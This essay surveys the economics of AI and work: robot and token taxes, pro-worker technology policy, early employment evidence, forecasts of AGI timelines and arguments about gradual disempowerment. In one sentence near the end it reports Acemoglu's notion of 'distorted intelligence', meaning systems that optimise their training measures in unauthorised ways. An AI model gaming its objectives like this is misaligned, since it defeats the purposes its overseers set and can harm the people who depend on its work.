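Most economists start out opposed to taxing robots because of a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They showed that if a government can set its other taxes well, it should tax what people earn and spend, and let firms produce as cheaply as they can. Later work has found limited exceptions. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, found that a robot tax is worthwhile while the workforce still includes people who trained for routine jobs and can no longer switch. Once that generation retires, the best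 rate is zero. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimated a best rate of between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also showed that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising.

The "automation tax" that Acemoglu and colleagues examined in 2020 would apply only to tasks that people still do almost as cheaply as machines, which is where so-so automation happens. At their preferred rate of 10.15 percent, a firm would automate such a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than that. If nothing else in the tax system changed, employment would rise by 1.14 percent. They would combine this tax with a slightly lower general tax on capital, so that firms bought more machines for the work machines do best. In their model, an automation tax would be unnecessary if Congress set the ordinary tax rates correctly.

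It is hard to see how a tax office could run such a system. Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the 2020 paper, noted that tax law can distinguish buildings from computer programs, but not programs that help workers from programs that replace them. Firms would relabel their purchases. Zwick observed that consultants already help companies reclassify parts of new buildings as equipment to get faster deductions, and that these consultants have formed a professional society.

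Even an honest official could misjudge which automation was so-so. Katz wrote that driverless lorries might seem to save little while putting many drivers out of work, but they could make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets and new local delivery jobs appear. He also cited French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition. A factory barred from automating for a modest saving may lose its orders to competitors abroad.

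Politicians and AI executives have revived the idea anyway. In October 2025 a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff called for a robot tax on large companies, along with a 32-hour working week. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested a "token tax" in May 2025 that would take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue for the government to redistribute. Tokens are the fragments of text AI companies use to meter their services.

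Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, would accept a token tax only on final use. A household would pay it on a chatbot subscription, much as it pays value-added tax, but a law firm would not pay it on the AI that drafts its contracts. They would reserve taxes on robots and computing power for a distant stage in which autonomous AI systems use much of the economy's output, so taxes on human spending would not reach it. This makes sense as a way of raising money, which is the purpose they consider, but a token tax on final use would do almost nothing to discourage automation, because the businesses that automate would be exempt.

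### When steering is better than redistribution

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) starts with a government that can move money from winners to losers at no cost. Such a government has no reason to interfere with technology for the sake of incomes, because it can let firms choose whatever produces most and then share out the proceeds. Korinek and Stiglitz then consider a government that cannot make transfers at all, and find that it should give up some output in exchange for technologies that raise the pay of poorer people. Real governments fall between these two cases, since they can make transfers but only at some cost.

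Suppose that, in their model of automation, output peaks at £100 when machines do 40 of 100 tasks, and workers receive £60. If policy moves five of those 40 tasks back to people, output falls by only about 50p, because machines were barely better at them. Workers gain about £4.70, and the owners of machines lose about £5.20. Suppose instead that the government left technology alone and gave workers the same £4.70 through taxes and benefits, losing 20p of every pound it collected to administration and weaker incentives. That would waste almost £1.20, so steering technology is the cheaper way to help. But moving another five tasks would reduce output by three times as much as moving the first five, and would help workers less. The example therefore supports a moderate push, provided officials can identify the right five tasks.

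Steering is therefore worth more where the safety net works badly. In a later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) add that the case for steering grows stronger as machines begin to make labour less valuable, but eventually weakens because there is little pay left to protect. They argue that governments should then shift towards redistribution, and that any remaining steering should aim more at human well-being than at workers' productivity.

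One of their results is hard to reconcile with the slogan of augmenting workers. If labour and capital are complements across the economy, which they consider more plausible, a government that wants higher wages should favour inventions that make capital more productive. Such inventions make the limited supply of workers more valuable, while an invention that lets each worker do more has the same effect on wages as adding workers.

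The 2021 version also gives a political reason for steering: large transfers to people without work may be hard to sustain. But a government too weak to keep up transfers may also be too weak to redirect an industry. The best answer is that steering, where it works, leaves workers with wages that don't depend on each new budget, which is also what Brynjolfsson wants for them. The government would still need enough political support to start steering.

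### From clean energy to nurses' licences

Acemoglu set out an early programme in a 2021 Boston Review forum, *AI's Future Doesn't Have to Be Dystopian*. His model was renewable energy, where public research money, subsidies and changing social norms had helped make an expensive technology cheap. Rediet Abebe and Maximilian Kasy replied that what matters is who controls the data and computing power, because those people choose AI systems' objectives. If they are right, a subsidy can change what the owners find profitable, but the owners still choose the objectives.

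*Power and Progress* partly answered that objection. Acemoglu and Johnson kept the subsidies and the rebalanced taxes, and added proposals to break up the largest technology companies, tax digital advertising, and create collective organisations through which people could bargain over their data. They rejected a universal basic income as a main solution, preferring measures that keep people in good jobs. Later in 2023, they and Autor published a much more cautious memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*. They asked the US government to tax hiring workers and buying machines equally, limit workplace surveillance, fund research into tools that complement people, and set up a centre of AI expertise that could also advise schools and health programmes on what to buy.

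All of these ideas reappear in some form among the nine directions that Acemoglu and colleagues proposed in 2026. Health care and education now come first because the government is already a dominant customer in both, accounting for 43 percent of American health spending and 92 percent of spending on schools. Their precedent is a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records. Adoption rose from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all of them in under a decade. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, could similarly pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools.

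Other proposals are new or more specific. Prize competitions would let rival teams try different designs, although the three economists doubt that many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States. Looser licensing rules would let nurses and paralegals use AI to do work now reserved for doctors and lawyers. The proposals again include antitrust enforcement, this time through closer scrutiny of mergers and predatory pricing, without the earlier call for break-ups.

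The 2026 paper's proposal on "expertise theft" bears most directly on the Turing Trap. Companies increasingly train AI on recordings of their own employees' work, and the employees can become expendable once the training is finished. The paper calls for a law giving workers some ownership of their capabilities and creative output. In the earlier example of the technician whose employer turns her diagnoses into software, this right would let her demand payment before she lost her bargaining power. But the paper gives no details, and one worker's refusal would have little effect if a colleague agreed to be recorded, so the right would probably have to be combined with collective bargaining.

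### Whether officials can choose the right tools

Critics such as Tadepalli doubt that a grant committee can know which inventions will help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, conceding that such work is "challenging to target" in the abstract, so they turn to particular sectors. A hospital system can at least try a tool on its own wards and see how it affects nurses' jobs and patients' health. The health records law is a mixed precedent, because public money spread the software quickly but many American doctors complain that it gave them more paperwork.

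The objection has much more force against grants, prizes and public purchasing, where someone has to choose which technologies to support, than against equal tax rates, antitrust enforcement and licensing reform. Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives because, if labour becomes cheaper to employ and training cheaper to provide, firms can find out through the market which tools make good use of people. He suggests a larger earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low-wage Americans. Katz also thought it more practical to subsidise workers at risk of losing their jobs than to tax particular machines.

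These workable measures look a lot like ordinary redistribution. Governments have topped up low wages for decades without calling it technology policy. But a payment that people receive only if they work affects hiring in a way that a cash grant to everyone does not. If a wage subsidy makes the worker in the first illustration cheaper than the machine, it changes the firm's choice of technology as well as the worker's income.

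Such broad incentives are poorly targeted. The carbon tax that Brynjolfsson takes as his model works because inspectors can measure carbon, but nobody has a unit for augmentation. A payroll tax cut rewards every kind of employment equally, so it would make it cheaper to employ both certified aircraft mechanics and the untrained "kid with a screwdriver" who follows a machine's instructions. Broad incentives can raise the number of jobs, but they do little to protect the value of expertise, which is the goal of the 2026 paper.

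### What unions and lawmakers have done

Unions have adopted the language of pro-worker AI, mainly the parts about power. In its "workers first" agenda of October 2025, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, asked for stronger bargaining rights, protection of workers' intellectual property and a voice for workers in AI research. The same year, Britain's Trades Union Congress called for a pro-worker innovation strategy, with conditions on public research money so that it does not fund the replacement of staff. It had drafted its own bill on AI at work in 2024. None of these proposals binds employers.

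Contracts have gone further than requests in shaping how AI is used. The 2023 agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work and from forcing writers to use AI. In December 2023 Microsoft agreed with the AFL-CIO to bring workers' views to its developers and to stay neutral when certain workers organise. The writers had scarce skills and a strong union, so call-centre staff may struggle to match their success.

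Lawmakers have mostly proposed to monitor AI's effects or limit how managers use it. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. California's legislature passed a bill that year to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised that AI would complement American workers and proposed tax-free help with AI training. Less than three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed the law that made full expensing of equipment and software permanent.

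## What AI has done to work so far, and whether people will stay necessary

The early evidence suggested that generative AI helps inexperienced workers most. For *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gave some of them a chat assistant earlier than others. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. The least skilled improved by about 30 percent, while the best worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. Agents with the assistant and two months of experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months of experience.

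The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so it in effect passed their know-how to beginners. But the study covered only people who already had jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) points out that when junior staff get more done, an employer can take on more work or hire fewer juniors. We cannot tell from a productivity study which will happen.

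### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Payroll records suggest that many employers are hiring fewer young workers for jobs that AI can help with. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, an American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations ranked highest and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the highest-ranked occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 divided by 110 is about 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

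The 19 percent gap does not mean that 19 percent of jobs disappeared, because almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and trains as an electrician widens the gap twice, since the more exposed jobs have one fewer worker and the less exposed jobs have one more. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent. Employers mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, while dismissals and base pay changed little.

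The finding that matters most for the Turing Trap is that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where AI mostly does the task for the user. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff, where people mostly use AI to complement their own work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that AI reproduces textbook knowledge well but not the kind people pick up through practice. That would explain why beginners could gain the most from an AI tool and still be the first people employers stop hiring.

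The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and part of it appeared before ChatGPT. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring point the same way but now depend more on how the researchers set them up. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away," sounding surer that the pattern would last than of its cause.

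### Studies that find little effect, or another cause

The strongest evidence that AI has had little effect on work so far comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, but the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average changes larger than 1 percent. About 8 percent of workers said chatbots had created new tasks for them. Some of these workers did not use chatbots themselves, such as teachers who checked whether pupils had used them.

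This design is better than comparing occupations because employers' policies measure exposure more directly. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, and a study of employed people can easily miss those who were never hired.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Bharat Chandar, one of the payroll study's three researchers, had earlier found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the main US household survey. The two results are compatible, because the payroll study also finds little effect on workers as a whole, and the household survey includes too few young people in each occupation for precise estimates about them.

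A more serious challenge comes from *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), in which Morgan Frank and colleagues found from unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Interest rates were also rising then, and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They add that by November 2022 exposed jobs had only returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, and that they fell below it afterward.

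Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at companies that adopted AI, again mainly through slower hiring. This doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. AI is probably part of the reason young people are having trouble entering these occupations, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the post-pandemic slump.

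### What chatbot records can measure

The payroll study's division between automation and complementary use comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task and takes the result, and as augmentation, the index's term for complementary use, if the user works through the task with Claude or asks for feedback. In the January 2026 edition, 52 percent of conversations on the consumer app were augmentation and 45 percent were automation. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software use it much more for automation, which made up 77 percent of their use in the September 2025 edition.

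These figures describe how people use a chatbot, not how many workers employers want. A lawyer who asks Claude to format a bibliography has automated a task, but no firm will employ fewer lawyers because of it. An engineer who spends all day improving code with Claude counts as augmented, even if the engineer now does the work of three people and the firm has cancelled two vacancies. Because the index counts conversations, it gives a five-minute task the same weight as a week's project, and it cannot capture jobs that firms decide not to advertise.

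The classification still seems to contain some information, since young workers' outcomes differ according to it. But it would be a poor target for policy, because an AI company could raise its augmentation share by making its chatbot ask more questions.

### Acemoglu's forecast of a small effect

If AI has changed employment only slightly so far, that fits Daron Acemoglu's forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. When one part of the economy becomes slightly cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy.

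Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect tasks making up about 20 percent of the US economy, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of the economy. He took an average labour-cost saving of 27 percent from two experiments, including the customer-support study. Labour is a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost saving on those tasks was about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. He lowered this to 0.53 percent because later uses of AI would involve harder tasks than the experiments did.

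The 20 percent figure now looks much too low. It is based on ratings of what language models could do around the time of GPT-4, and Acemoglu wrote in July 2026 that models had since advanced far faster than he and many others expected.

The 23 percent figure came from a study of whether computer vision was cheap enough to replace workers, and AI has become much cheaper since. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Price is not the only obstacle, because firms also have to reorganise. Nearly half of American workers were using generative AI by 2025, but many used it for small parts of their jobs.

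The evidence on savings is the most mixed. The Danish workers saved 3 percent of their time, far less than the 27 percent that Acemoglu assumed for affected tasks, though the 3 percent is an average over all their work. At the other extreme, the programmer Jarred Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that AI agents had translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

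Doubling all three inputs would multiply the forecast by eight, to about 5 percent over ten years, or half a percentage point a year. That would be a substantial gain but nothing like an industrial revolution. A much larger effect would have to come from what the calculation leaves out, such as new products or faster scientific research, or from AI taking over so much of the economy that a formula for small changes no longer applies.

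Acemoglu defended his caution in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, an essay in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI* (July 2026), republished in translation by the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). He repeated his estimate that AI would take over no more than 5 percent of human work within ten years and raise GDP by about 1.5 percent. The GDP figure is higher than the productivity figure because it includes the effect of extra investment. He noted that New York and London had power stations by 1881, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s.

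His other example is speech recognition. In 1997 he began dictating to a program called Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already about 95 percent accurate. Then its maker was sold to a company that collapsed, later owners turned to hospitals and businesses, and by his account dictation on a personal computer is only slightly better today than in 2000. A good technology can go to waste for decades. But a long delay is a poor guide to how fast the next step will come, because in 2022 OpenAI released a free transcription model that developers could build into almost anything.

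The essay also gives a new reason why companies may neglect pro-worker tools. Businesses plan for automation because they expect to be offered nothing else, and technology companies see those plans and conclude that there is no demand for other tools. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) reports that Acemoglu therefore put a change of perspective ahead of any single policy. A few successful demonstrations could have a large effect if each side is waiting for the other, but they would have little effect if pro-worker tools are just less profitable.

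### The quarrel with The Economist

In August 2026 The Economist published a long attack on Acemoglu under the headline "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*, the magazine faulted his 2024 forecast, which former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers had also criticized, and Acemoglu conceded he had missed "agentic AI". The magazine also criticized *Power and Progress* for linking the cotton gin to slavery. Much of the rest concerned Acemoglu's older research on why some countries are rich, which has no bearing on whether anyone can steer AI.

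The Economist printed Acemoglu's reply a few days later. According to Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026), he called the article hostile, weak and in bad faith. He was especially annoyed that it cited anonymous economists who had supposedly revealed their low opinion of him over drinks. He asked whether the magazine would print a letter saying that people had told him they thought just as little of subscribing to it.

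He has a point about the drinks, but missing agents was a large mistake for a forecast that depended on what software would be able to do. That mistake does less damage to the argument for steering AI, which doesn't depend on AI being weak. Acemoglu's allies also have doubts about that argument. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) took his side but called his proposals "all too vague".

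### Is AGI still distant?

In a February 2026 paper, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson doubted that AGI was close and assumed that most expert work was not ready for automation. Ten months later, that assumption is much harder to defend for software. Work on the scale of the translated program used to occupy whole teams for months. But a person still supervised the translation, and translating code is easier than most expert work because tests can show whether the new version behaves like the old one.

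AI has also advanced in research, where work is harder to check. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research and let it choose the experiments while a separate agent ran them. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. People usually expect to keep making judgements like which experiments are worth running.

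In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier. Its forecasters all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, so the forecast depends on a few uncertain numbers and on the assumption that progress in AI research carries over to everything else.

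Acemoglu still thinks the labs may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than general intelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he uses the term for systems that optimise the measures they were trained on in ways nobody authorised, and that become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. Joshua Gans replies that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. That seems right, and the distinction may matter less for workers than Acemoglu hopes, because an employer can replace staff with a system that sometimes goes badly wrong if the system is cheap enough and the employer does not pay for all the damage.

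More evidence may not bring economists and technologists closer to agreement soon. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they start from different beliefs about how the world changes, and remain far apart even when they have an incentive to agree. The history of electricity supports the economists, but it is risky to plan on AGI being decades away when the forecasters who follow it most closely keep predicting earlier dates.

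### What fails if AI can do nearly everything

New tasks protect workers only while people do them better than machines. Technology has raised the demand for labour mainly by creating new tasks, but these will no longer raise it if AI can learn them as soon as somebody invents them. Expertise would lose its value for the same reason. An AI tool that trained aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft would be pointless if the AI could direct a robot to do the work.

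Some people would probably still have jobs, because physical work may take longer to automate than office work, and many customers will want a human nurse, priest or footballer. But a job does not guarantee a good wage. If software and robots can do a worker's daily tasks for £5, no employer will pay a person much more than that. Displaced office workers would also compete for the remaining physical jobs.

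If a machine costs a small fraction of the wage, the argument about wasteful automation also fails, because replacing people would save a great deal and the saving could, in principle, compensate everyone. Equal taxes on labour and equipment would not keep people in work either.

Brynjolfsson's argument about power doesn't depend on AI being limited, so it still holds, and becomes more urgent, if AI overcomes its current limits. Pro-worker tools could also still help before then, but policies to promote them may take too long to work. The electronic health records law that Acemoglu and colleagues cite as a precedent took most of a decade to work.

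### Losing power without a takeover

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the worry about power beyond wages by comparing AI to oil. A government that relies on taxes needs productive citizens, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments that rely on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and some have neglected or repressed their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies a similar income that does not depend on the public. They also predict that firms will automate from the bottom of the hierarchy up, beginning when they stop hiring junior staff, which resembles the pattern in the payroll records.

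The oil comparison is suggestive, but political scientists dispute how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Drago and Laine accept that institutions can resist the curse, and they want to strengthen democracy and spread control of AI widely before people lose their economic value.

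In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without people. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and a film that nobody watches makes no money. As AI takes over these roles, each institution can drift away from what people want, even if no AI rebels, and the drift in one makes it harder to correct the others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits lobbying a government that no longer needs workers' taxes.

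The three accounts differ most on who ends up with the power. Brynjolfsson expects it to go to the people who own the technology, while Drago and Laine expect it to go to the governments and companies that control it. Kulveit and colleagues think even these owners and institutions may lose control, because an owner who insists on making decisions personally will fall behind competitors who leave them to AI. That outcome would be the hardest to fix by redistribution. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would solve much of the problem Brynjolfsson describes, but it would not help if shareholders no longer controlled the companies.

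It is also the most speculative. People have kept control of many institutions they do not understand in detail, and a government could use AI to strengthen public oversight or to avoid it. But voters would rely on rights alone, without the economic leverage that helped earlier generations win those rights.

### The case for automating everything

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize in 2025 with the aim of automating all work. The company sells simulated workplaces in which AI models practise the tasks of a job. The founders estimated that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, which gives an idea of how much a company could make by replacing them.

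*The future of AI is already written* (2025) argues that nobody can choose augmentation over automation for long. Inventors who have never met often make the same discovery at about the same time, and societies on separate continents independently developed farming, cities and writing. The essay concludes that technology follows a path that people discover but do not design. A country that refuses a useful technology falls behind those that adopt it. In its view, AI that can replace a worker completely will eventually be worth more than AI that needs a worker beside it, so somebody will build it.

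They also think people should welcome full automation, because it could produce enormous wealth and speed up medicine. People who no longer earned wages could live on dividends, rents and government benefits. Delay also does harm, since people die of diseases that faster research might have cured. Brynjolfsson himself makes a similar point in his story about Daedalus, which shows how poor we would be if technology had stood still.

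The historical argument is better at showing that an invention will appear than at showing how people will use it. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, although both countries had the same scientific knowledge and similar engineers. Governments have also kept some feasible technologies, such as human cloning, out of use for decades. But cloning was never worth trillions of dollars, and competition between companies and countries makes AI much harder to hold back. Mechanize may well be right that full automation will come.

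Its account of what happens next is much weaker. Most households own too few shares to live on the dividends, so they would depend on benefits, and the founders give no strong reason why owners would keep paying for those benefits once they no longer needed anyone's work.
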